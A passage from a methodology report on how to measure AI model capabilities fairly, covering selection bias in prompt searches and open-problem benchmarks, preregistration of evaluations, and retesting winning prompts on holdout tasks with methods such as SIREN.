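Adamczewski and Bloom report these five resolutions because each is mathematically interesting however they obtained it, but they don't treat 5 of 68 as a benchmark score, since the number of tries and the budgets varied. By October 29, 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), marks whether each solution came from a benchmark run, from one of Epoch AI's extra attempts or from outside. Since the 17 include problems solved by anyone, with any budget and with or without AI, 17 of 68 (25%) isn't any model's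 score.

Many of the outside solutions came from a single release. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's October article *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* reported that OpenAI had removed three over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's October post *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

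The model produced something worth posting on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. It fully solved fewer, because the 372 include partial progress. Without the total, a reader couldn't tell whether the 372 results came from 400 problems or 40,000. The single prompts also limit how much mathematical help people could have given. To work out how much computing power each result took, a reader would also need to know how much OpenAI used on all 4,000 problems.

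### First Proof and the best of four

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that its contributors have solved but not published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten problems, without human help, and had experts referee the proofs. A solution passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Tao's essay quotes this result, which takes the best system's result on each problem.

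| System | Problems passed | Total cost | Cost per problem passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |
| Any of the four | 7 | $9,116 | $1,302 |

The four systems submitted 39 solutions, of which 17 passed. To get all seven problems solved, a user would have to pay for several systems and then work out which answers were right. A proof written in Lean can be checked automatically, but First Proof needed 30 expert referees to check the solutions, and some of the wrong answers were hard to recognise. On one geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced its answer from a theorem that matched the problem almost exactly, but the earlier paper it cited for the theorem doesn't contain it.

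In this batch, the systems together solved only slightly more problems than the best one did alone. ProofCouncil produced nothing on one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service. Two other systems that use the same model solved it, and Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that ProofCouncil would have too. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gives the best system's score as "six or seven". The combined figure is much more misleading about the other systems, especially Momus, which also had timeouts.

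ProofCouncil's six is the highest of four scores on only ten problems, so some of its lead could be luck. The third batch, in October 2026, gives some evidence that the lead was real. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, and three other systems four, three and none. The system that solved three had declined to submit five of its ten solutions, so its success rate is 30% if missing answers count as failures and 60% if they are excluded.

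In the first batch, in February 2026, participants instead ran their own systems, and nobody verified how much they helped those systems. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems it had presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". Picking out a correct proof from wrong ones is part of the work, and it can require an expert when the proofs are written in ordinary prose.

### Problems that have survived earlier attempts

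Leaving out failures makes a model seem better than it is. Choosing open problems can make it seem worse, because earlier attempts to solve them have usually failed.

Suppose a list holds 1,000 open problems. A model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 of them per try and no chance of solving the rest. On the first pass it solves about 50, or 5% of the list. Those problems then leave the list, and the second pass solves about 25 of the remaining 950, or 2.6%. The third solves 12 or 13 of 925, or 1.4%. The measured success rate has fallen by nearly three quarters, although the model hasn't changed.

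Bloom selected his 68 conjectures from 652 that were still open after many people had tried AI on his site's problems, and he looked for the hard ones. For the OEIS list, Tsoukalas and colleagues started from 2,649 conjectures and asked a Gemini model to pick 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. Nearly half of the final 492 concern sequences whose catalogue entries list no links or references, which suggests that few people had worked on them. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of the OEIS subset at $200 per problem and none of Bloom's 68 at $300 per problem.

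Some tests go further and include only questions that a model has already got wrong. In Miller's example from the start of this report, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so it gets half of them right. If a test-builder runs the model once and keeps only the questions it failed, its score on the new test is zero by construction. But some of those failures were bad luck. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the average chance on the questions that remain is

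E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p] = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

The same model would therefore get about 33% on a second run. A new prompt that does nothing would seem to raise the score from zero to 33%, unless someone also reran the old prompt.

The filter doesn't affect all models equally. A model used to select the questions failed them partly through bad luck, while a model with different weaknesses may find many of them easy. First Proof's organisers tried their problems beforehand on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of these solved any of the final ten. The organisers didn't try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because they couldn't get access with a guarantee that the provider would keep no data. Momus runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it was tested on problems that its base model had already failed. The effect was probably small, since the organisers discarded only two problems at that stage.

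Humanity's First Exam kept only easy questions that some earlier model had failed. Even so, the five best models got 96% to 98% of its 544 questions right on a single try. Their error rate on easy questions in general should be lower than the 2% to 4% they got wrong here. To work out how much lower, a reader would need to know what share of the candidate questions the filter rejected and how often the models fail on those.

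### What a report has to disclose

A reader can compute a success rate only if the report gives all of the following:

- the list of problems, how the researchers chose it, and whether they fixed it before the first attempt;
- the number of attempts on each problem, including crashed runs and the rule for counting them;
- the model, the agent set-up and the spending or time limit for each attempt;
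- what counts as a success, with complete solutions separate from partial progress and from answers found in old papers;
- the total cost of successes and failures together;
- the human help, from the first prompt to the choice of which answer to publish.

A report needs to list the results for each problem separately. For GPT-6 Astra's longer search, a total of 14 successes in 192 attempts would not have shown that it solved one problem in all six attempts and never solved another. With the full table, a reader can calculate the share of problems solved at least once, the success rate on each problem, and the average spending per solved problem.

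A company can publish these numbers for its own search, but nobody has them for a search by a crowd. For an informal public experiment in June and July 2026, First Proof asked participants to send a complete transcript and a record of the resources used along with each solution. Such records document the human help and resources behind the successes, but they omit people who tried and had no solution to send.

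A register of attempts would include people who failed if they signed up before starting. Otherwise, organisers who know who took part could ask a random sample how many tries they made. Suppose 10,000 people enter a contest and produce six checked proofs. If 200 entrants, picked at random, report an average of three tries each, then all the entrants together made about 30,000 tries, and about 0.02% of tries succeeded.

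## Preregistering a prompt search

Entrants who sign up before they start are doing a simple form of preregistration. A preregistration is a public, dated record of a test, its pass threshold and the planned analysis, made before anyone sees the results. Many psychologists adopted the practice in the 2010s, after several studies showed how easily honest researchers could reach false findings.

### What psychologists learned

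In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated thousands of experiments in which there was no effect to find. A researcher who plans one test and runs it gets a significant result in 5% of such experiments. They then gave the simulated researcher four ordinary freedoms:

- to report either of two outcome measures, or their average;
- to add ten people per group if the first result wasn't significant;
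- to adjust for the participants' sex, or not;
- to drop one of three experimental conditions.

Each freedom alone raised the false-positive rate to between 7.7% and 12.6%. All four together raised it to 60.7%. With real data, the same freedoms produced the false result that students who listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" became nearly a year and a half younger.

Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis. The researcher may choose the analysis that seems obvious given the data, but would have chosen a different one if the data had come out differently. The usual error rates assume that the researcher would have run the same analysis either way.

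This could easily happen in the invented contest. Suppose the best prompt gets 58 of the 100 questions right. The organisers reread the questions and remove six they judge ambiguous. The prompt had missed five of the six, so its score is now 57 out of 94, or 60.6%, and it passes. The six questions may really be ambiguous, and the organisers ran only one analysis, but they wouldn't have reread the questions if the prompt had scored 62.

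In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. The winner's curse would produce a fall like this, because the journals had mostly published significant results. Some replications also differed from the originals in their participants or setting, which may have contributed.

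In a registered report, a stricter form of preregistration, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the results exist. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers. Bias probably explains part of that gap, since researchers are unlikely to guess right 96% of the time. It doesn't explain all of it, because many of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may prefer the format for ideas they doubt.

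The word "preregistered" can mislead, as a retraction in 2024 showed. John Protzko, Jon Krosnick and colleagues, including prominent advocates of preregistration, had published *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* (2023). Four laboratories had discovered 16 effects and retested one another's, and 86% of the replications were significant. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper partly because it claimed preregistration for analyses that the team hadn't preregistered. The editors also objected that the team had chosen measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The researchers accepted the error about preregistration but disputed the other concerns. They had registered plans for the separate experiments, but not the analysis behind the claim in the title. The organisers of a prompt contest would repeat this mistake if they made every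 entrant log a prompt but chose the headline statistic after seeing the scores.

### A registration for the invented contest

The organisers can let people word their prompts however they like and still fix in advance every rule for reaching a verdict from the scores. Nobody can list beforehand the prompts people will think of, and trying to would lose the benefit of having 100 people search. For the invented contest, these rules fit on one page.

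| Item | What the organisers register before the contest opens |
|---|---|
| Claim | The winning prompt gets this model above 60% on new questions of the same kind. |
| Model | The exact version and provider, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort and the length limit for answers. The model has no tools. |
| Tasks | 500 questions from one source, split at random into a search set of 100 and a holdout set of 400. Nobody runs a prompt on the holdout set until there is a finalist. |
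| Faulty questions | Two reviewers check all 500 before the contest opens. The organisers remove none afterwards. |
| Scoring | One answer per question, which a program compares with the key. Refusals and unfinished answers count as wrong. If the server fails, the organisers ask the question again. |
| Size of the search | 100 people, one prompt each, one scored run each. The organisers neither stop early nor accept a 101st entry. |
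| Finalist | The prompt with the highest search score. The earliest entry wins a tie. There is no second finalist. |
| Verdict | On the 400 holdout questions, 259 or more right is a pass and 220 or fewer is a failure. Anything between is undecided. |
| Report | All 100 search scores by question, the holdout score, withdrawn entries and the total cost, published by a stated date whatever the verdict. |
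| Changes | Each change carries a date and a reason. The report also gives the verdict under the original rule. |

The thresholds of 259 and 220 are where the whole 95% confidence interval lies above and below 60%, respectively. If the finalist's true rate is exactly 60%, it passes about 3% of the time. A prompt with a true rate of 65% passes a little over half the time, and one with a true rate of 70% almost always passes. Organisers could instead simply require 240 correct answers, but then a prompt with a true rate of 57% would pass about 12% of the time.

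Suppose again that all 100 prompts have a true rate of 50% and independent errors. Under the original rules, at least one prompt passes about 94% of the time. Under the registered rules, the finalist scores about 62.5% on the search set, then gets about 200 of the 400 holdout questions right and fails about 98% of the time. Nearly all of that improvement comes from using new questions. If the organisers registered the original contest and scored the winner only on the search set, its score would be just as inflated as before, although readers would know it was the best of 100.

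The registration adds protection for the holdout set. If the first finalist fails, the organisers will be tempted to try the runner-up. If they test ten finalists whose true rates are all exactly 60%, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one pass rises from 3% for a single finalist to about 25%. They will also be tempted to extend the deadline or loosen the scoring program.

The registered size is a minimum as well as a maximum. Otherwise, organisers who hope the model will fail could stop after five weak prompts and announce that nobody had found a prompt that passed. If the finalist fails after a full search, the organisers can say only that this search didn't produce a passing prompt, because other people might still find one.

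When the bar is a single success, such as one solved problem, the organisers register the list of problems, the checking method, the spending limit per problem and the number of tries. Registering these makes the resulting success rate and cost credible. The organisers need no holdout set to show that a proof is correct. AlphaProof Nexus's run on all 353 formalised Erdős statements partly followed this pattern, since the list existed before the search.

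### A register for a crowd

A contest with a fixed number of invited entrants can manage with one registration. If anyone may take part, the organisers also need a register in which every entrant logs an attempt before seeing its score. One workable version goes like this:

1. The entrant submits the prompt, the model, the task and the spending limit.
2. The register gives the attempt a number and a time, which nobody can delete.
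3. The organisers' own software runs the prompt and adds the score, so the entrant can't hide a bad one.
4. If the entrant withdraws or the run crashes, the attempt remains on the register with that outcome.

The denominator is then the number of logged attempts. Because the prompts are saved, a statistician can also check how similar they are.

The main weakness of a register is that it misses prompts people try before they log anything. Suppose each of the 100 entrants tries 50 prompts at home on the official questions and submits the best one. The register shows 100 attempts, but the entrants have tried 5,000 prompts, so a reader who corrects for 100 attempts will correct too little. If all the prompts have a true rate of 50%, their errors are independent, and home scores repeat exactly in the official run, the expected top score rises from about 62.5% to about 68%.

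A similar trick in research is to register a study after running it. Carro, Burnell and colleagues call this covert "post-registration" in *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations. They expect public registration to discourage it because reviewers can ask for changes to the plan. Even a small required change is awkward for someone who has already collected the data.

Contest organisers can strengthen this defence by releasing the scored questions only after entries are locked. Entrants can then practise on other questions as much as they like. Practice may improve their prompts, but they can't use it to pick prompts that happen to do well on the scored questions by luck. The register only has to cover attempts on the scored questions.

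This doesn't work for famous open problems, because everyone already has the question. Someone who privately got a proof with her 300th prompt can log that prompt, run it again and appear to have succeeded on the first try. Organisers might notice if nearly all logged attempts at a hard problem succeeded, which would suggest that people were logging prompts that had already worked. They could also rerun some of the winning prompts several times, but a prompt that works reliably may still have taken 300 tries to find.

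A register can also overstate the number of failures. Someone who wants a model to look weak could log thousands of hopeless attempts, and a careless entrant could log the same attempt many times. A single success rate for the whole register would then mean little. The organisers would have to list results by entrant and by prompt, and decide before opening the register how to count abandoned attempts.

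### Protocols for AI evaluations

Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases:

1. **Goals.** The evaluators write down why they are running the test, what they are testing and how much uncertainty they will accept.
2. **Design.** They choose and justify a method and specify the analysis.
3. **Plan.** They set out a timeline and resources, then file everything so far in a time-stamped repository. They may keep this registration private or make it public.
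4. **Data collection.** They run pilots, record any changes these lead to, and then run the full test.
5. **Analysis.** They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. **Conclusions.** They write a final report, explain every departure from the plan, and file the report beside the registration.

The second phase includes naming an "estimator", the main number or model that the evaluation will produce. For a prompt contest, the organisers must first decide which of the four questions from the start of this report they are answering, because the winner's performance on new tasks, the average yield of such a search and an ordinary user's result each need a different estimator. Carro and colleagues apply the same thinking to red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They see its aim as estimating risk from the probability and impact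 of the problems found, rather than collecting as many problems as possible.

The phase descriptions cover prompt choice only in general terms. Evaluators who plan to red-team a model state how they will generate hostile inputs, whether by hand, automatically or both. Contest organisers would have to add a maximum number of prompts and a rule for choosing a finalist.

The fifth phase needs particular care in a prompt search, because the evaluators look for unexpected patterns and adjust the analysis plan before they carry out the planned analysis. The organisers did this when they removed six ambiguous questions. Explaining the change in the final report makes it visible, but the organisers still chose it after seeing the data, so the one-page registration also requires a verdict under the original rule.

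There is little evidence yet that the protocol improves evaluations. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with six cases, including a search for prompts that make GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produce false statements. Five apply the phases to studies that other researchers had published, and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show that the protocol fits many kinds of test, but they can't show whether registering beforehand would have changed the results.

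The UK's AI Security Institute designed its elicitation protocol mainly to avoid underestimating models. Its researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against leaks between training and test data. They then fix glaring failures and exhaust the prompting techniques that might raise the score. This last step has no natural stopping point, so a team that follows the protocol may try a great many prompts. That gives the team more reason to record how many it tried and to score the final prompt on new tasks.

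The institute's researchers report both negative and positive results to one another so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. The institute can therefore tell how many experiments it has tried, not just how many worked. Outside readers could tell only if it published those records. The institute also preregisters some of its tests, partly to speed up its work, according to Carro and colleagues.

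The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more specific advice about prompts in its July 2026 guidance. Evaluators record every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and they also record the settings they discarded. They divide the test questions into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for free exploration;
- 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning the prompt;
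- 20% to 30% for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning.

The network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It warns that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers matter more. In the invented contest, the rule would leave 20 to 30 of the 100 questions for the final score. The standard error would then be about 10 points, which is too large to tell a 50% prompt from a 60% one.

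Evaluators who keep all these records can report how many prompts they tried, but the guidance sets no limit on that number. Preregistration appears only in the glossary, as best practice. Under the glossary's demanding definition, the team reviews and approves both the experiments and a draft report of the results before it starts setting up the model for testing. The guidance doesn't cover red teaming, agents or the interpretation of results, so someone running a contest between agent set-ups would need further advice on all three.

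NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft sets out voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes four principles in the draft for designing a test: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization (NIST's term for elicitation).

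Keeping results comparable can conflict with getting the best performance from each model, because a standard prompt may understate what some models can do. The network's approach is to use identical scoring in all cases and to set how far the prompts may differ based on the purpose of the test.

The NIST draft also warns that the statistical analysis may not account for variation due to prompt format. It encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for each question and to qualify their claims, and it treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. These disclosures would help a reader recalculate the winning prompt's lead if they also covered the losing prompts.

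The Princeton University comment objects that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a way of trading cost against uncertainty. It calls for making repetition a basic requirement and for having evaluators rephrase each prompt without changing its meaning and report how much the score moves. In their own study of 14 models, the researchers ran every task five times. These checks would expose a prompt that owes its score to one lucky run or an accident of wording, but they would not remove data noise.

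To test a claim about what people can achieve with a model's help, researchers need a comparison group that works without the model. Such experiments are called uplift studies, and Carro and colleagues consider their own protocol less suitable for them. On November 24, NIST released a draft of separate guidance for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### Cost, rigidity and secrecy

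Registration takes time, and AI companies often test a model in the last days before a release. Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol doesn't suit very short deadlines or routine tests whose methods everyone already knows. They recommend it when the results will serve as evidence, for example in an audit. As for the time required, they argue that most of the work, such as specifying the analysis, has to be done anyway, and that doing it early can reveal that a test has too few questions while there is still time to add some.

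In the invented contest, the holdout test adds 400 model answers to the 10,000 used in the search, an increase of 4%. Most of the extra work is writing the 400 new questions, which would take an expert ten weeks full-time at an hour per question. A shorter holdout test would take less work but would leave more contests undecided.

Others worry that a fixed plan will stop researchers from following up surprises. Carro and colleagues answer that researchers may depart from the plan as long as they explain why. Some departures are unavoidable, for example if the provider withdraws the model halfway through or a winning prompt turns out to exploit a fault in the scoring program. But a plan with enough exceptions no longer constrains the researchers, even if they explain each one. A sensible reader will trust a change more if the organisers made it before they saw the scores, or if the change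 made the claim harder to support.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle when the test concerns a subject such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The tasks could show attackers what to attempt, and attackers could use a winning prompt directly. Publishing the questions would also let future models train on them.

Organisers can deal with much of this by publishing part of the preregistration and sealing the rest. They can publish the date, the number of tasks, the number of tries, the spending limit and the finalist rule, which rarely help an attacker and are what readers most need to judge selection bias. They can give the tasks and prompts to a review board or another trusted third party, as Carro and colleagues suggest for sensitive evaluations. They might release the sealed part after a fixed delay, or show it only to auditors.

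They can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed document, which is a short string that a program calculates from the file. Changing even one character of the file changes the string, and nobody can work back from the string to the text. When the organisers reveal the document, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that it matches. They should add some random characters to the file before they seal it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess at a short, predictable plan and test each guess against the fingerprint.

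Sealing plans allows a different kind of selection. A company could seal 20 plans with different pass thresholds and later reveal only the one whose threshold its model met, and every date and fingerprint would still be genuine. To prevent this, the registry has to show how many sealed plans each organisation has filed for each model and require the organisation to account for all of them by a set date.

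## Retesting the winning prompt on unseen tasks

The winning prompt's search score is inflated even if a plan was registered, so measuring how well the prompt works requires running it on tasks that played no part in choosing it. The usual design has two stages. First, people search freely on a search set, where they can read the model's mistakes, copy one another and rewrite their prompts. The organisers then freeze the winning prompt, along with the model version and settings, and score it once on a holdout set.

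### Why the second score is unbiased

A score on randomly drawn tasks is right on average for any prompt that people chose without using those tasks. If â is the frozen prompt,

E[holdout score | â] = true success rate of â.

The search score lacks this property because the organisers picked â for doing well on the search tasks. The equation holds whether people tried 50 prompts or 50,000, and however similar the prompts were. Unlike a correction without new data, retesting therefore doesn't require an estimate of the effective number of candidates.

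The holdout tasks must come from the population that the claim is about, and the organisers must publish the score even if it disappoints them. They also can't use the score to improve the prompt and then retest on the same tasks, because the holdout set would gradually become part of the search. The score is an unbiased estimate only of the frozen prompt's performance, and that prompt may not be the best one in the pool.

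### An example with 400 tasks

Suppose organisers have 400 tasks and a pass mark of 60%. They split the tasks at random into a search half and a holdout half, and let 50 people submit one prompt each. The prompt that scores best on the search half gets 128 of the 200 tasks right, or 64%. On the holdout half it gets 114 right, or 57%.

The standard error of the second score is √(0.57 × 0.43/200), or 3.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 64%. The 60% bar is inside that interval, so the organisers have not shown whether the prompt passes. With 200 holdout tasks, the whole interval is above 60% only if the prompt gets at least 134 right, and below 60% only if it gets 106 or fewer. With about 1,050 tasks, a score of 57% would put the whole interval below 60%.

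The drop of 7 points is about what luck alone would produce. If all 50 prompts had a true rate of 57% and independent errors, the best search score would average about 65%. But the drop is a poor measure of how much luck raised the winning score in this search, because the holdout score could be several points too high or too low.

Combining the halves would keep half of the boost that the winning prompt's score got from luck during the search. The organisers may still be tempted to do it, because 242 right answers out of 400 is 60.5%, just above the bar.

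### How to divide the tasks

A larger search set helps the organisers pick a better prompt, but it leaves a smaller holdout set, so they measure that prompt less precisely. The table shows this trade-off for 400 tasks and 50 prompts, using the normal model from earlier in this report. The prompts' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points around 50%, and their errors are independent.

| Search tasks | Holdout tasks | Winner's true lead over the average prompt | 95% margin on the holdout score |
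|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 350 | 2.6 points | ±5.2 points |
| 100 | 300 | 3.5 | ±5.7 |
| 200 | 200 | 4.4 | ±6.9 |
| 300 | 100 | 4.9 | ±9.8 |
| 350 | 50 | 5.0 | ±13.9 |

Starting from an even split, moving 100 tasks from the holdout set to the search set improves the winning prompt's score by only half a point but widens the margin of error by nearly 3 points. Organisers who need to decide whether the model passes should therefore keep at least half of the tasks for the holdout set, though anyone who mainly wants a good prompt can use more of them for the search.

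Fang and colleagues divide the tasks three ways. Researchers use 10–20% of them to explore, reading errors and rewriting prompts as often as they like. They then stop editing and compare a fixed list of candidates on another 40–60%. They use the last 20–30% to score the winner. Separating the first two stages stops people from rewriting prompts to suit the tasks that will decide the winner. With 400 tasks, though, the final score would rest on only 80 to 120 of them, with a margin of error of about 9 to 11 percentage points.

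A random split can still put near-copies of a question in both halves. Kelly and colleagues' Humanity's First Exam, for example, contains 136 families of four closely related questions. The organisers should assign each whole family to one half. Otherwise a prompt fitted to two questions in a family will also do well on the other two, and the holdout score will partly measure how well the prompt fits tasks that people have already seen.

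### Retesting several finalists

The search set often can't show which of the leading prompts is best, so organisers may want to retest several. Each finalist's holdout score is unbiased, but the highest of those scores will on average overstate that prompt's true pass rate. If every finalist has a true rate of 57% and their errors are independent, the highest score on 200 holdout tasks would be about 2 points too high on average with two finalists, and about 4 points too high with five.

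The organisers can avoid this by naming one main finalist before the retest and treating the others as secondary, or by reporting all five with wider intervals. Five 99% intervals, each about 9 points either way instead of 7, will together cover all five true rates at least 95% of the time. If the organisers want to choose the best finalist and then quote its score, they need a third set of tasks.

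### SIREN: many splits and soft weights

A single split wastes some information, since half of the tasks only choose and the other half only measure. It also depends on which tasks happened to fall in each half. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split EvaluatioN) that divides the same tasks many times. It starts after the search has ended:

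1. Freeze a shortlist of prompts from the search.
2. Take a pool of questions that the search didn't use, and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Use the scores on the first half to give each prompt a weight. Higher scores get more weight, but every prompt gets some.
4. Multiply each prompt's held-out score by its weight and add up the results.
5. Repeat for ten random splits and average the ten totals.

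The weight of prompt k is

exp(sₖ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where sₖ is its score on the scoring half, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over the shortlist. The "temperature" τ controls how strongly the weights favour the leader. As τ approaches zero, the leader gets all the weight.

When two prompts are nearly tied, a change in a few answers can switch the winner. Zhang and colleagues use soft weights instead of picking the leader because their formula for the uncertainty doesn't account for those switches. In simulations with two prompts, 95% intervals based on picking the leader contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 94% to 96% with soft weights.

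To calculate an interval, they work out how much each question contributes to the final estimate. A question contributes directly when it is in a held-out half, and indirectly when it is in a scoring half and shifts the weights. They subtract the average from each contribution, multiply the result by a normally distributed random number, and add up the products. Doing this 2,000 times shows how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of questions. In each repetition, a question keeps the same random number for all models and search budgets, which preserves the correlation between scores on the same questions. Not repeating the search keeps the calculation to milliseconds, but it also means the interval leaves out the variation between searches.

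### What the SIREN experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro with 11 open-weight models. They searched for prompts with random search and with DSPy, a toolkit that writes and tests instructions automatically. Each search used 100 questions and one of four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, which made 176 combinations of model, subject, search method and budget. Random search produced a shortlist of ten prompts and DSPy a shortlist of six. Each subject had more than 1,000 other questions for the evaluation.

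They compared SIREN with three simpler ways of reporting a score: the top score on the whole evaluation pool, the winner's held-out score from one split, and the average of such held-out scores over ten splits. The table shows how far each exceeded the paper's reference value on average, in percentage points.

| Subject and search method | Top score | One split | Ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
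| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The first column doesn't measure the winner's curse, because its reference is the average result of SIREN's own weighting rule rather than the winning prompt's true success rate. At the temperature used, τ = 1, that rule gives the best prompt little extra weight. Suppose one prompt on a shortlist of ten scores 40% and the other nine score 30%. The best prompt gets 10.9% of the weight, compared with 10% under equal weighting. The weighted score is 31.1%, close to the plain average of 31%. If the best prompt's true success rate is 40%, reporting 40% would be correct but would count as an error of 8.9 points.

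The ten-split results suggest that much of the gap is of this kind. That method scores the winning prompts on questions that weren't used to choose them, so its scores don't benefit from the same luck. They still exceeded the reference by about 1.0 point on average over the 176 combinations, compared with 1.85 for the top score.

For Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, random search with the smallest budget produced a top mathematics score of 23.4%, compared with 19.2% for the default prompt. The one-split and ten-split results were 23.3% and 23.5%, so anyone planning to use the top prompt had good reason to prefer it to the default. The reference was 17.5%, and by that standard the search had made the model worse.

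In Appendix D.2, Zhang and colleagues compare each method with a target that matches its rule. For the top-score report, the target is the score the top scorer on a fresh sample would achieve.

| Method | Average error | Average size of error | Correct on whether tuning beat the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | +0.22 | 0.22 | 165 of 176 |
| One split | −0.66 | 1.28 | 126 |
| Ten splits | −0.44 | 0.56 | 148 |
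| SIREN | −0.05 | 0.24 | 165 |

On this comparison, the top score does about as well as SIREN, but the 0.22 points leave out most of the luck in the top score. Zhang and colleagues made their "fresh" samples by redrawing questions from their recorded table of answers, and they treated each prompt's average in that table as its true rate. Any luck a prompt had on the recorded questions therefore counts as quality. If ten equally good prompts had independent errors and a true rate of 30%, the top score on 1,251 mathematics questions would be about 2 points too high. Correlated errors and real differences between prompts would reduce this, so the true inflation could be anywhere from a fraction of a point to about 2 points.

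The paper's simulations isolate the effect of luck better because every candidate has the same true rate, so the weighting can't matter. On 500 questions, the top score was 1.5 points too high with three candidates, 3.1 with ten and 4.0 with 50. SIREN was never off by more than 0.3 points. In a similar simulation with 50 candidates, an ordinary 95% interval around the top score contained the true rate only 49% of the time.

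SIREN works as its designers intended, but few organisers need its main estimate. With τ = 1, it predicts the result for someone who picks a shortlisted prompt almost at random. Organisers who will use the winning prompt need that prompt's score on a holdout set.

### What each kind of repetition supports

"We replicated the result" can refer to several different checks. The easiest is to run the same prompt on the same tasks again. This shows whether the score depended on a lucky run, but it doesn't remove the data noise. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B each of 1,001 law questions ten times with each of five prompts, using settings that make its answers vary. The answer changed between right and wrong in only 11.6% of the question-and-prompt pairs. In the 400-task example, a rerun on the search half could easily give about 64% again and lead the organisers to believe that the prompt passes.

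The holdout test runs the frozen prompt on new tasks of the same kind, and its result supports a claim about that kind of task. The 57% in the example is evidence about the population from which the organisers drew all 400 tasks, but only weak evidence about anything else.

A claim about a broad ability needs retesting on new types of task, because new programming tasks can't show how well a model does other kinds of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, with length measured as the time a human expert would need. Its main suite covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that time horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates but differ greatly in length, and METR expects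 them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. As an extreme case, METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

The most demanding check is for an independent team to repeat the whole search with its own people, prompts and tasks. This tests whether a search of this size usually finds a prompt this good. Even if the second team finds no such prompt, the first team's prompt may still work. Rerunning only the first team's prompt can catch mistakes in the software or scoring, but it doesn't show how often such a search succeeds.

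Zhang and colleagues tried this on a small scale with one model and the law questions. They ran the search ten times, using five sets of 100 questions and two random seeds for each. The chosen prompts averaged 35.2% on separate questions. One run's shortlist, with SIREN's soft weights, scored 0.47 points lower, with a 95% interval from 2.98 points lower to 1.89 points higher. Ten searches were therefore too few to show that the two results were within a point of each other.

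### METR's development and test suites

In its 2024 example protocol, METR recommended testing agents in two stages. Evaluators first improve the agent on development tasks, which include the public part of METR's task suite, and can change the prompt, the software or the model itself. They then measure the agent on tasks that METR hasn't published. Under the protocol, they have improved the agent enough if another team could not quickly and predictably raise its score on the test tasks.

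METR's (2024) guidance also separates "spurious" failures in the final test from "real" ones. A spurious failure comes from something like broken software, and evaluators may fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Evaluators make a good-faith effort to fix real weaknesses in the agent using the development tasks, but they don't correct any that remain in the final test.

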